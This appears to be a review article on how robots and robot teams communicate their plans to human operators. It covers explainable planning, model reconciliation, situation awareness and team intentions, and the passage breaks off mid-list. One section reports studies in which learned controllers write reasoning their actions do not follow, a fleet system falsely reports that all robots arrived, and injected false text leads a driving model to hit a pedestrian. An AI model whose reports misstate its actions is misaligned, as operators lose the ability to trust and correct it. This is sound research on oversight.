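# Communicating the plans and intentions of robots and robot teams to human operators

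## What operators see of a robot's plan and what they need to know

Communicating robot plans to human operators is a research problem in robotics, automated planning and human factors (the study of how people work with machines). An operator, or supervisor, sets goals for one or more robots, approves or monitors their plans, and can intervene. A plan is the sequence of actions a robot has selected to reach a goal. A team's plan also includes who does what. A planner is the software that searches for a plan. In this literature, a robot's intention means what it is committed to doing next and the goal it serves by doing so, without implying that the robot has a mind.

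An operator outside a damaged building might order a robot to inspect a room at the far end, then see on the floor plan that the robot's planned route is plainly longer than the straight corridor to that room. *Balancing Explicability and Explanations* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2017) describes a similar case staged with a real robot. Rubble blocked the corridor that the commander expected the robot to take, and a collapsed wall had opened another passage. Both changes were on the robot's map but not on the commander's.

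The operator now needs to know four things: what the robot is doing, why it is going that way, what it will do next (for example, if the gap in the wall turns out to be too narrow), and whether the plan is sound. A plan is sound if the robot can carry it out, it does what the operator asked for, and no clearly better plan exists. Answering one of these questions can leave the others open. An operator may fully understand the reasoning behind a plan that is bad because the robot's software mistook a dark patch of wall for a gap. Or the plan may be sound but opaque, meaning that the operator can see it on the screen but not the planner's reasons for choosing it.

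### From steering one robot to approving plans for several

Someone who steers a robot by joystick usually knows why it turned left. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) describe the older human-in-the-loop arrangement, in which the person makes the plans and approves the actions, and so knows the reasons for them. In a human-on-the-loop system, the software makes and carries out its own decisions while the person supervises.

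Hastie, Robb and colleagues (2019) describe what the operator of a robot team on an offshore energy platform does. The operator sets a goal such as "inspect the north tower" and the software works out the rest. The operator may then choose between alternative plans, approve only part of a plan, modify it, redefine the goals, or take over by remote control. Most of these tasks require some understanding of why the software produced that plan, because it is hard to improve a plan without knowing what it was meant to avoid.

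In practice the old and new arrangements coexist. In *MOSAIC*, Oberacker, Richter and colleagues (2026) put one operator in charge of five robots in a Swiss quarry that stood in for the Moon. At the mission level, the robots claimed objectives from a shared list by themselves. At the task level, the operator could send a chosen robot to a specific spot or trigger a ready-made behaviour. At the driver level, the operator drove a robot directly. Other field exercises, covered later, have put about 100 robots under one person, who can do little driving with that many.

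### What a planner takes in and what it returns

In the textbook form, which Chakraborti and colleagues use, a planning problem consists of a set of facts *F*, a set of actions *A*, an initial state *I* and a goal *G*. Each fact, such as "this passage is clear" or "the robot is at the door", can be true or false. Each action has a cost, preconditions that must hold before the robot can take it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. The initial state lists the facts that are true at the start. The planner returns a sequence of actions π = ⟨a₁, a₂, …, aₙ⟩ that leads from *I* to a state in which *G* holds. The plan's cost is the sum of its actions' costs, C(π) = c(a₁) + … + c(aₙ), and an optimal plan has the lowest cost of any plan that reaches the goal.

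In the damaged building, the map is part of *I* and the robot's abilities are part of *A*. Constraints can be written as preconditions, such as letting the robot drive down a passage only if the passage is clear. The planner might minimise metres travelled, minutes taken or battery charge used. Removing just the fact that the corridor is clear can change the best plan completely.

Planners for robot teams often use scores. Each robot in the quarry scored every open objective *p* from its expected state *s* as a weighted sum of features, u(s, p) = Σ w·f(s, p). The features *f* included a fixed reward for work the robot was good at and penalties for distance and battery use. The operator could set the weights *w*. A robot skipped any objective for which a teammate had registered a higher score.

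This planner is about as readable as planners get, but its choices could still puzzle people. One of the five robots, a wheeled robot called Husky, kept choosing objectives close to where it already was because the crew had put a heavy penalty on long movements after seeing wheels slip on wet ground in the preceding days. Someone who joined the crew that morning would have seen only a robot ignoring most of the quarry. When a robot drives past a rock it could have measured, the cause may also be a number that applies to a different robot. The team intention, which is what the team as a whole is committed to, can be invisible in the behaviour of each member.

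### Displaying a plan and explaining it

A route drawn on a map shows the operator only the plan, π. It leaves out the facts, preconditions, goals and costs behind the plan, and many different combinations of these would produce the same route.

*Explainable Planning* (Fox, Long and Magazzeni, 2017) distinguishes making sense of a plan from explaining why the planner made its decisions. In its example, a planner for an electricity network reversed the current through a transformer early in the afternoon because demand at the evening peak would be too high to leave room for reconfiguring the network. A timetable of actions would list the reversal hours before the evening supply without showing how the two are connected. Saying that the reversal brought the planner closer to its goal would not explain it either, since that is true of nearly every action in a plan. The paper also points out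 that plans can be judged by different metrics. If one plan takes longer but costs less than another, an operator who wants to save time and a planner that minimizes cost will favor different plans, even though neither has made a mistake.

Giving the operator all the planner's inputs is probably not enough. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that users have considerably less computational ability than a planner, so they can have the same facts and still fail to reach the same plan. The damaged-building work provides a little evidence for this. Chakraborti and colleagues had 27 people judge whether routes on a map were optimal. Participants gained 50 points for a correct answer, and lost 20 for a wrong one and 5 for each explanation they requested. Even when the route was the best one on their own map, they asked for an explanation about a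 third of the time. This figure comes from 40 cases, and the scoring rewarded caution.

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review of research for the US military, makes a similar distinction based on time. Display transparency continuously shows the operator what the system is doing, while explainability provides the logic or factors behind an action or recommendation in retrospect. The committee expects that people under heavy workload cannot absorb long explanations, so these belong before a decision, if there is time, or in the debriefing afterwards. In practice the two overlap. For example, a map that marks the corridor "blocked" next to the chosen route shows both what the robot is doing and a reason for it.

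Operators also need to know whether the plan is sound. Tuzov, Vizitei and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Boundaries of Typed Plans for Natural-Language Robot Fleet Control*, traced typed commands through a language model and a fleet planner to twenty simulated robots. A well-formed plan could still assign the wrong work, and a plan with the right assignments could send robots through a space too tight for them. In one run, a repeated request for a column produced a line abreast, which passed the format check. In another, the system reported "All agents arrived" while one requested robot was still at its starting position. A replan had dropped that robot from the arrival check.

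Some planners offer stronger guarantees, but only under certain conditions. The solver in *NSDL* (2026), a planner for robot teams, either returns a plan with a schedule or rejects the request with a reason, but an accepted plan may still fail if the scene doesn't match the state the plan assumes. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), a survey, treats planning as something that continues while the robot works, so the robot may no longer be following the plan the operator approved ten minutes earlier.

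### Situation awareness and workload

The operator is trying to maintain what human-factors researchers call situation awareness. Mica Endsley defined it in 1988 as perceiving the elements in one's environment (level 1), comprehending their meaning (level 2) and projecting their status in the near future (level 3). In the damaged building, level 1 is knowing that the robot is on the east side with half its battery left. Level 2 is knowing that it went there because the corridor is blocked. Level 3 is expecting it to reach the room in four minutes and perhaps to lose radio contact on the way. The levels roughly match "what", "why" and "what next", and the operator uses them to judge whether the plan is sound.

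The National Academies cite a meta-analysis in which Endsley found 47 studies where situation awareness predicted performance. That count does not include any studies that looked for the link and did not find it.

Workload, the demand a task places on the operator's attention, thought and action, grows with the number of robots. *FleetScape* (2026), which presents an interface for drone fleets, describes operators who switch between single drones and the whole mission while piecing the scene together from camera feeds, status panels and flat maps. Researchers use a measure called fan-out to estimate how many drones one person can handle. It compares the time a drone stays active with the time the operator spends interacting with it.

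Researchers measure workload in different ways, so their figures can't be compared directly. In the quarry, Oberacker and colleagues measured how long the operator was busy, which was 78.2% of the mission: 31.4% driving robots by hand, 27.3% actively monitoring and 19.5% troubleshooting. Laboratory studies more often use the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on how demanding the task felt. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) used that index and a self-rating of situation awareness, and found that people monitoring aerial vehicles had lower awareness and higher workload than people monitoring ground vehicles. Self-ratings of awareness can mislead because people who are confident but wrong about the situation will score well.

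Explanations can also add to operators' workload. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang showed 26 students recordings of missions in which several drones changed their behaviour and the screen automatically showed the reasons. When several events happened at once, 83% of the students could not understand or verify them all. The study was an early design exercise with no comparison group, and it led to changes in the interface.

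All of this applies even more to a remote operator, because a co-worker in the same corridor can see and hear the robot. *AI Challenges in Human-Robot Cognitive Teaming* (Chakraborti, Kambhampati and colleagues, 2017) describes a search-and-rescue scenario in which a robot moves to catch a board that is about to fall on its human partner. The partner needs to understand the robot's next move within a second or so, and can see the board. A bystander needs to know even less, mostly where the robot is heading. The remote operator has to approve the whole plan using only what the interface provides. Hastie and colleagues add that people tend to trust remote robots less than nearby ones, and that underwater vehicles may be in contact only occasionally. Their example of a useful exchange is an operator asking why an underwater vehicle is spiralling up and learning that it needs a GPS fix. That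 manoeuvre could look like a fault on a depth display.

### Accepting bad plans and rejecting good ones

An operator who approves plans can err by accepting a bad one or rejecting a good one. The commander with the old map in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) might reject a valid plan after judging it suboptimal or even unsafe. Accepting a bad plan is called automation bias when the operator follows the machine's suggestion and ignores evidence against it. More automation may encourage this bias. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026), a survey, cites work by Wong and Seet in which supervising more robots raised workload and could reduce situation awareness, while greater automation could lead to complacency.

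Calibrated reliance means accepting good plans and rejecting bad ones. A single success rate can hide an operator's failure to do this. If a planner is right nine times in ten, an operator who approves everything is also right nine times in ten but has caught no bad plans. A study therefore has to report both how often operators accept bad plans and how often they reject good ones. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments on AI advice, Raees and Papangelis (2026) argue that trust questionnaires are a poor substitute for these measures because people can trust a system and follow it without telling its good advice from its bad.

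*Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions* (2018) observes that a planner is most helpful when it proposes something the user would not have done, which is also when the user needs an explanation before approving the plan. An operator who accepts only familiar-looking plans therefore gains little from the planner.

Operators' experience affects when they intervene. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 people watched recordings of a simulated robot exploring tunnels, with its planned path on the map, and stepped in once per recording when they thought it needed help. Novices stepped in earlier than intermediate and experienced participants, who gave the robot more time to recover on its own. The direction of this difference is believable, but the statistics are weaker than they look, because only five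 participants were experienced and the analysis treats the 108 trials as if each had come from a different person. Every recording also led to a failure that the researchers had built in, so the study cannot show how often novices would interrupt a robot that was working properly.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

Formal analysis can prove that an explanation is sufficient, or the shortest possible, given certain assumptions about the operator. Such proofs exist for model reconciliation, which explains a plan by correcting the facts on which the operator's picture differs from the robot's. Chakraborti and colleagues' proofs assume that the robot knows the operator's picture and that the operator can compute as well as the planner. Their own study casts doubt on the second assumption, because participants asked for help with plans that were already optimal on the participants'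 maps.

Surveys can show what people want to ask a robot, but not whether the answers would lead to better decisions. Laboratory experiments can test that, because the researcher decides who gets which display and knows which plans are bad. Their weakness is the choice of participants, since 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices.

Field exercises show whether an arrangement can work at all amid mud, radio trouble and broken robots, but they seldom show which part of it was responsible for the result. In the quarry campaign, water damage disabled the robot that was supposed to detect rocks automatically, so the operator had to enter objectives by hand. There was only one final mission and no comparison condition, so nobody can tell how much of the 78.2% workload came from the interface and how much from the water damage.

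## Formal accounts of why one robot's plan puzzles its operator

The same route can puzzle operators for different reasons. One operator might have an old map. Another might have the right map but not know that the robot avoids heat. A third might know every relevant fact but not have time to compare the thousands of plans that the software compared. Each needs a different explanation, so it helps to separate the causes before turning to the methods.

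### Four sources of opacity

In the damaged building, the robot and the commander had different information, because only the robot's map showed the rubble. They can also differ in what they believe the robot's actions require. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Fetch, a one-armed wheeled robot that has to tuck its arm and lower its torso before it drives. To an operator who doesn't know this, the tucking looks like a wasted step, but ordering the robot to skip it may tip the robot over.

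A robot's plan can puzzle an operator whose facts are all correct if the robot's goals or costs differ from those the operator assumes. Hanni and Zhang (2021), in *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming*, describe a robot that fetches valuables from a burning building. The supervisor has the floor plan and knows where the fire is, so expects the robot to take the shortest path. But the robot is sensitive to heat and assigns a high cost to a long corridor near the fire. A better map would not help the supervisor understand the robot's choice. Husky's plan was puzzling for a similar reason, since a heavy penalty on long movements kept it in one corner of the quarry.

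An operator may also have the same facts and goals as the robot, and judge plans by the same criteria, yet still be unable to see that the plan is the best one because the search is too large to follow. A robot with ten rooms to inspect can visit them in 10! = 3,628,800 different orders, even before battery stops and deadlines are considered. Comparing the robot's order with the one the operator had in mind might resolve the confusion, but supplying more facts would not, since the operator already has them.

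Finally, a robot may have no readable plan. In *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots*, Sado, Loo and colleagues (2021) distinguish deliberative agents, which plan using a symbolic model of the world, from reactive agents, which choose one action at a time in response to what they sense. They classify model-free reinforcement learning as reactive. In this method, a controller learns by trial and error without building a model of the world, so it has no stored list of next steps to display, and no precondition or cost to cite in explaining why it turned left.

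These causes often occur together. The formal methods below deal mainly with differences in facts and costs, which are the easiest to write down.

### Model reconciliation

Earlier planners explained their decisions from their own model, as if the listener shared it. Chakraborti and colleagues call this a soliloquy, useful mainly to an expert debugging the planner. Their alternative uses two models. The robot plans with M_R, its own version of the planning problem. The operator judges the plan using M_H, which has the same form but may differ in content.

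Let C(π, M) be the cost of plan π according to model M, and let it be infinite if the plan would fail to reach the goal in that model. Let C_min(M) be the cost of the cheapest plan in M. The robot's plan is optimal in its own model, so C(π, M_R) = C_min(M_R). The operator has a reason to be puzzled when

C(π, M_H) > C_min(M_H),

which means that the operator can think of something cheaper.

An explanation E is a set of corrections to M_H. Each correction changes one item so that it agrees with M_R: a fact about the initial state, a goal, a precondition, an effect or a cost. Write M_H + E for the operator's picture after the corrections. The explanation is complete if

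C(π, M_H + E) = C_min(M_H + E),

so that the robot's plan is now as good as any that the operator could propose. It is minimal, or minimally complete, if no complete explanation contains fewer corrections.

The definitions follow findings in psychology about how people explain things to one another. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation – An Empirical Study*, a later paper by Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues with human participants, lists the properties they wanted to capture. Good explanations are contrastive (they set the choice against alternatives), selective (they leave out most of the causes) and social (they start from what the listener believes). Completeness makes an explanation contrastive, minimality makes it selective, and the use of M_H makes it social.

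In the Fetch example, the robot's plan is to pick up a block, tuck its arm, drive and put the block down. The minimal explanation that justifies this plan is a single correction, that driving requires a tucked arm. But if the operator later learns that driving also requires a lowered torso, and doesn't know that tucking the arm lowers the torso, the plan seems to lack a step. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define a monotonic explanation, which stays complete whatever other true facts the operator learns afterwards. For Fetch, it states that tucking lowers the torso and that driving requires a lowered torso. The shortest monotonic explanation is at least as long as the shortest complete one, but an operator who works with the same robot all day would probably be better off with it.

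The guarantee does not ensure that the plan is good, because every correction moves the operator's model towards M_R, and M_R can be wrong. If the robot has mistaken a shadow for rubble, a complete explanation will lead the operator to accept a bad plan. The authors mention that the operator could dispute the correction and update the robot's model instead, but their algorithms do not handle this. They also require every correction to be true according to M_R, and point out that without this rule the planner could generate explanations that contradict the robot's own model.

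### A worked example with four routes

Suppose that a robot can reach a room by four routes, A, B, C and D, which the operator believes cost 10, 14, 12 and 18. The robot has newer information. Rubble has raised the cost of A to 30, a detour has raised the cost of D to 25, and a locked door blocks C. The robot therefore takes B, which both agree costs 14. The operator expected it to take A, and believes that C also costs less than B.

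The models differ in three ways, so the robot could send any of 2³ = 8 sets of corrections. The table shows the sets that matter.

| What the operator has been told | A | B | C | D | Route the operator would now choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 14 | 12 | 18 | A |
| Rubble on A | 30 | 14 | 12 | 18 | C |
| Locked door on C | 10 | 14 | no way through | 18 | A |
| Rubble and locked door | 30 | 14 | no way through | 18 | B |
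| Rubble, locked door and detour on D | 30 | 14 | no way through | 25 | B |

Mentioning only the rubble makes the operator switch from A to C, which is still not the robot's route. Mentioning only the lock leaves A as the operator's preferred route. Mentioning both makes B the best route, so the two facts form a complete explanation. It is also minimal, because neither fact is enough without the other, even if the detour on D is mentioned too. The detour can be left out because the operator, though wrong about D by 7, already thought D was worse than B.

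An interface that described only the chosen route, B, would have nothing to correct, because the operator was already right about B. The paper calls this approach a plan patch explanation, which covers only the differences that affect actions in the plan. The robot's reasons for choosing B all concern the routes it did not take.

Minimal explanations can leave out a much larger share than one fact in three. Chakraborti and colleagues tested their method on standard planning problems, creating each M_H by randomly deleting preconditions and effects from M_R. With ten differences between the models, minimal explanations contained one to three corrections in the block-stacking and rover problems. In the logistics problems, which had five differences, they contained four or five. Real operators do not forget things at random, so these figures are not estimates for a control room.

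Finding the smallest set takes a lot of computation, because *n* differences give 2ⁿ candidate sets and testing each one may require solving the planning problem again. With three differences, the search took between 2 and 19 seconds on four block-stacking problems. With ten, it took between 48 seconds and almost two hours. A shortcut that replaces the full optimality test with simpler checks was faster in some cases but did not guarantee a complete explanation. In two logistics problems, it returned three corrections where a complete explanation needed five.

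### Answering "why not route A?"

An operator who asks "why not A?" has named a foil, the alternative that the plan has to beat. The robot can now give a shorter answer, that rubble has raised the cost of A to 30, while B costs 14. This one fact answers the question, but the operator now prefers C and may well ask "why not C?" next. A complete explanation would answer every such question in advance. When the operator is busy and cares about only one alternative, a contrastive explanation, which answers only the question asked, is often better.

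*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) describes a method that answers contrastive questions using M_R and the operator's question, without needing the operator's beliefs, M_H. The method adds the question to the robot's planning problem as a constraint. For "Why not A?", the robot plans again with A as a required part of the route. The new plan costs 30, which is 16 more than the original. Requiring D gives a plan that costs 25, or 11 more than the original, and requiring C gives no plan.

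The answer is a cost, however, and it may not convince the operator. An operator who believes that A has a cost of 10 will want to know where the figure of 30 comes from, and the explanation must then include the rubble. The comparison also helps when the search is too large, because an operator who cannot check three million visiting orders can still compare two, provided the interface shows where their costs differ.

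On this account, an operator who asks "why not D?" already believes that D is worse than B, with a cost of 18 against 14, so there is no mistaken belief to correct. The system can infer from the question that either it is wrong about what the operator believes, or the operator wants something from D that the cost leaves out, such as a look at the rooms along the way.

### Explaining the plan or taking the expected route

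The robot could avoid the conversation by doing what the operator expects, which is called explicable planning. It looks for a plan π that works in M_R and for which C(π, M_H) ≈ C_min(M_H), even if another plan has a lower actual cost.

Whether that is sensible depends on the burden of explaining. Suppose each fact carries a penalty of 3, in the same units as the routes, for the time needed to send and read it. Taking B and explaining it totals 14 + 2 × 3 = 20, while taking A without explanation totals 30. Explaining adds 6 to the total for the best route and conforming adds 16, so the robot should explain. Conforming becomes the better choice when the penalty per fact exceeds 8, which could happen over a poor radio link or in an emergency. In general, a robot can also explain a little and conform a little, but that doesn't help here. After hearing only about the rubble, the operator expects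 C, which is locked, and after hearing only about the lock, the operator still expects A.

The arithmetic depends on a judgement about how many metres of driving a few seconds of an operator's attention are worth, and the four-route example uses an assumed answer. Conforming also has a drawback that is not in the formula. An operator who approves A expects the robot to arrive after 10 units and then watches it struggle for 30, so the puzzle arises during the drive instead of at the planning stage. If the operator had expected route C, the robot could not have conformed at all. Chakraborti and colleagues make the same general point in their empirical study, that an explicable plan may be too inefficient for the robot or even infeasible.

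Hanni and Zhang add that operators' expectations change as they watch the robot. In their fire example, the robot's optimal plan avoids a long corridor near the fire but later takes a short passage right beside the fire. An operator who has inferred from the first move that the robot avoids fire will find the second odd. Hanni and Zhang's planner prefers a slightly longer plan that avoids both the corridor and the passage. The operator understands the detour because they have already seen the robot avoid the fire.

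### Legible motion and the remote operator

A related line of research asks how a robot's movements can reveal its goal to somebody watching. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) model the observer as someone who infers the goal with Bayes' rule. For each possible goal G,

P(G | path so far) ∝ exp(−[C(path so far) + V_G(now) − V_G(start)]) · P(G),

where V_G(x) is the lowest cost of getting from x to G, and P(G) is how likely the observer thought the goal was beforehand. The expression in square brackets is the detour, meaning how much longer the journey to G becomes if the robot begins it this way. A goal that would make the path so far look wasteful loses probability. Legible motion raises the probability of the true goal as early as possible.

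For example, a robot might be heading for the right-hand of two doors at the end of a hall, which an observer initially considers equally likely goals. Halfway along the direct path, the detour might be 0 if the right-hand door is the goal and 0.4 if the left-hand door is. The observer then gives the right-hand door a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−0.4)), or about 60%. If the robot swings out to the right instead, the detours might be 0.5 and 2. The probability rises to about 82%, but the robot has made a detour of 0.5. The exaggerated path is less efficient than the direct one and less predictable for someone who already knows the goal.

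Motion that reveals the robot's goal helps an onlooker in the hall, who doesn't know where the robot is going and has to step aside in time. A remote operator usually chose the goal. If P(G) is already close to 1, the operator learns almost nothing about the goal from the motion and instead wants to know why the robot took this route. The operator also sees the robot as a marker on a map, perhaps with delays and while watching several others, and could mistake a deliberate curve for a steering fault. Where robots choose their own destinations, as they did in the quarry, the interface can label the destination, so the robot doesn't need any extra driving to reveal it.

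The formula also assumes that the observer calculates costs as the robot does. In the four-route example, an operator who doesn't know about the rubble sees the robot pass the entrance to A and continue towards B. On the operator's map, this is a poor way to reach the room. The formula then lowers the probability of the true goal and raises that of any other destination that route B serves well, so the robot's efficient motion makes the operator's inference worse.

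### When the system is wrong about the operator's beliefs

Model reconciliation and explicable planning both need M_H, and so does legible motion if the observer's costs may differ from the robot's. Chakraborti and colleagues assume that M_H is available in the same formal language as the robot's model, though they say a real system would have to learn it. In their empirical study, they concede that this may be a strong assumption but defend it for search and rescue, where the team starts with a shared blueprint of the building. The assumption is reasonable for the first few minutes, but after an hour of camera feeds and radio calls, the operator's beliefs no longer match the blueprint, and no file records them. In their paper on human-robot teaming, Chakraborti and colleagues say more bluntly that a teammate's knowledge and goals are not directly available, and that any model of them is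 likely to be incomplete and uncertain.

Some errors do little harm. If a colleague has already told the operator about the rubble, the robot's explanation repeats one fact and still works. But the explanation fails if the operator has heard, wrongly, that B is flooded and would cost 40. The system has no record of this belief, so it sends the corrections about the rubble and the lock and calculates that the operator must now prefer B. The operator actually prefers D, at 18 against 40, and the robot's route looks even worse than before. Sending all three corrections would not help either, because the flood isn't on the list of differences.

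A robot that is unsure what its operator believes can prepare an explanation that works for several possible operators. Chakraborti and colleagues mention follow-up work on these conformant explanations in their empirical study. If the operator may or may not believe in the flood, the robot has to add a third fact, that B is clear. This raises the explanation's cost from 6 to 9, still well below the 16 for taking route A. With many possible misunderstandings, the list of facts eventually grows into the data dump that minimal explanations were supposed to prevent.

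Hanni and Zhang instead keep a probability for each candidate model and revise it as the robot acts. They assume that a person with model M_H expects plan π with probability

P(π | M_H) ∝ e^(−β[c(π) − c_min]),

where c(π) is the plan's cost in that model, c_min is the lowest cost available, and β says how strongly the person favours cheap plans. This has the same exponential form as the formula for legible motion, and it replaces the verdict "optimal or not" with a degree of surprise. Applied to the four routes with β = 0.5, it gives B a probability of about 9% before any explanation and about 88% after the two corrections.

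The belief update was tested on block-stacking problems with four possible misunderstandings, each present or absent, which gives 16 candidate models. Over ten problems, the simulated observer's belief in the robot's true model rose steadily but slowly, because most of the 16 models would have produced the same actions. Noise in the observations slowed it further. The method assumes that the true model is among the candidates and that the person sees every action the robot takes, but a supervisor of five robots does not see every action. An interface can log which facts it displayed, but the log offers only a guess at which of them the operator took in.

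The damaged-building study already cast doubt on the other shared assumption, that the operator can work out the best plan once the facts are right. Counting corrections is also only a rough guide to what will help, since *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* reports that several explanations can be equally short and that users value them differently.

### Whether learned controllers act on the reasoning they write

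These accounts all assume a planner with a model that an explanation can draw on. Many newer robots run on vision-language-action models, neural networks that take camera images and a typed instruction and return motor commands. Some of these models also generate a few sentences of reasoning before each batch of commands, for example that the drawer is already open and the bowl should go inside. This text is a plan with a reason only if it is related to what the robot then does, but it looks like one to an operator either way.

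Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish reasoning that improves performance from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model reached its decision. They show that agreement between words and actions is necessary for faithfulness but does not prove it. For example, a model can write "slow down for the pedestrian" and slow down, even if it produced the words and the action separately from the camera image.

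In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that ORION, a driving model, responds to its text but not to what the text means. Its text and its driving agreed in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the scenario and distance. The researchers then replaced the text while holding everything else fixed. A passage that had accompanied braking shortened the predicted path in 81.9% of steps, but the same words in random order did so in 81.4%. Repeating the single word "depicts" had almost twice the effect on distance.

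The driving of Alpamayo 1.5, another model, matched its own text less often, but the meaning of the text still affected what it did. When Nguyen and colleagues inserted text about a car ahead on an empty road, it travelled 20.1 metres less than normal in 5.9 seconds. This effect is useful to an operator who wants to correct the robot in words, but it is also dangerous. With a false message that the road was clear, the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials, although it had always stopped without the message. A stopped car filling the lane was obvious enough that the model ignored the false text. Alpamayo probably relied on the text more than usual because the simulator was unfamiliar, so the researchers treat these effect sizes as upper bounds.

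*Fast ECoT* (2025) uses a different measure of how much a robot's actions depend on its written reasoning. It makes the robot act after only the first few steps of reasoning and records how much the action changes. This shows that later steps matter, but a model that reacts to arbitrary words could also score well.

The results for robot arms are harder to reconcile. In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a model called DeepThinkVLA through the same 100 simulated tabletop episodes while varying its reasoning text. It succeeded in 86% of episodes with its original reasoning, 89% with corrected reasoning, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no reasoning. Reversing the stated action, so that "grasp" became "release", also gave 91%. None of these differences was statistically significant, though with 100 episodes the study could have missed an effect of up to about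 ten percentage points.

They also compared the model's stated intentions to grasp or release with what its gripper did next. The gripper moved as stated in 9.0% of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9% and hardly moved in the rest. Timing may partly explain the cases with little movement, because the stated intention is already to grasp in many steps where the arm is still on its way. It does not explain the opposite movements well. When the gripper did move, an operator relying on the stated intention would have been wrong about its direction more often than right.

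Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, tested the same model and found that its written reasoning had a large effect on its success. They gave it an instruction that named the wrong object, then inserted the reasoning it would have written for the correct instruction. This recovered 47.8 percentage points of the lost success rate. The result probably differs from the other study's mostly because of the set-up. The scene allowed ten different goals, so only language could identify the right one, and the instruction was wrong. The model needs the written reasoning less when the instruction is correct or the scene makes the task obvious. The set-up can't fully explain the difference, though, since wrong object names in the reasoning also lowered success by 20.8 points when the instruction was correct. A developer who wants to show such text to operators would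 have to test it on the tasks those operators supervise.

Training seems to influence whether a driving model's written reasoning affects its plan. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained models with and without various inputs. Leaving out written reasoning changed the planned paths little, but leaving out the vehicle's own state and navigation instructions changed them a lot. A model trained only on those text inputs, without images or reasoning, planned at least as well as the full version. A model that relies on these inputs can describe the traffic at length while continuing its previous motion.

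Designers can also choose whether a model writes its reasoning before it chooses an action or explains the action afterward. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared the two. When the reasoning came first, it influenced the action, and wrong reasoning cut a navigation score from 72.14% to 11.84%. Models that explained the action afterward performed better in both driving and manipulation. But an explanation written after the decision cannot have caused it, so its accuracy needs separate proof.

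In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) had the robot write its plan before acting and checked its actions against that plan. Without this check, the robot would write that it was going to pick up the soup and then grasp the cream cheese. They had the model propose several action sequences, simulated the outcome of each, and used a second model to pick the one that best matched the written plan. Success improved by up to 15% over earlier methods on tasks that recombined learned skills. This is attractive for an operator because the displayed plan now helps select what the robot does, at least where the simulation is accurate.

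Asking a model questions about the scene does not replace such checks. Chembu and Rao (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, found no correlation across models between answering causal questions correctly and predicting good paths. When a prompt described a change to the scene, the predicted paths either changed too much or barely changed. Models have also done poorly in unusual situations, where an operator would most want to rely on the text. Foutter and colleagues edited 66 driving scenes to add hazards such as a fire on the road or a falling cyclist. Their best model, which they trained for consistency between words and actions, responded properly in both its reasoning and its path in 7.6% of cases, and Alpamayo 1.5 did so in 4.6%. In one scene, Alpamayo wrote that it would yield to the cyclist, then planned to steer without slowing down.

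## Formal accounts of what a robot team intends

An explanation of one robot's plan can draw on that robot's map, goals and costs. In a team, a robot may move entirely because of another robot's situation, and the operator may not be looking at that other robot.

### Why R1 leaves the nearer task

Suppose that two robots, R1 and R2, have to inspect two sites, T1 and T2, and that each robot will visit one of them. The travel times in minutes are:

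| | To T1 | To T2 |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 3 | 4 |
| R2 | 5 | 12 |

A straight corridor would give these times. T2 is at the left end, R1 is four minutes' drive to the right of T2, T1 is three minutes past R1, and R2 is at the right end, five minutes past T1.

An operator watching R1 would expect it to go to T1, which is nearer, but the team finishes sooner and drives less if R1 goes to T2 and R2 to T1. Ignoring inspection time, this allocation, or assignment of tasks to robots, has a makespan (the time until the last task is finished) of max(4, 5) = 5 minutes and a total travel time of 4 + 5 = 9 minutes. If R1 went to T1 instead, R2 would have to drive the whole corridor to reach T2, so the makespan would be max(3, 12) = 12 minutes and the total travel time 3 + 12 = 15 minutes.

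The operator could know R1's position, battery, map and travel times perfectly and still think that it was going the wrong way. If R1 stayed where it is but R2 started in a side passage, 5 minutes from T1 and 4 from T2, sending R1 to T1 would give a makespan of 4 minutes and a total of 7, against 5 and 9 for the other allocation. R1's best move would change from T2 to T1 even though nothing about R1 had changed, so facts about R1 alone can't explain its choice. The explanation has to compare the robots. With R2 in its original position, sending R1 to T2 adds one minute to R1's trip and saves R2 seven.

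### Joint intentions

One way to describe the team's intention is to list what each robot intends, which is T2 for R1 and T1 for R2. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality*, many philosophers believe that individual intentions alone cannot explain joint action. Cohen and Levesque (1991), in *Teamwork*, use drivers to illustrate the difference between coordination and teamwork. Drivers who agree to travel as a convoy are a team, but drivers in ordinary traffic are not, even though they move at the same time and coordinate through signs and rules.

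*On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) describes how a convoy can fail when only individual intentions hold it together. Driver A leads driver B until B knows the way home. Each intends to do their part as long as the other does, and both know this. Then A realises that A doesn't know where B lives. The goal is now impossible, so A drops it and speeds off. Nothing in the arrangement obliges A to tell B. The convoy is fragile even if neither driver gives up. If B stops with engine trouble, A may conclude that B now knows the way and drive on. B may foresee this and be afraid to stop.

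Their remedy is a joint commitment. Let *p* be the statement that both sites have been inspected. R1 and R2 are jointly committed to *p* if three conditions hold:

1. They mutually believe that *p* is not yet true.
2. They mutually believe that both of them want *p* to become true.
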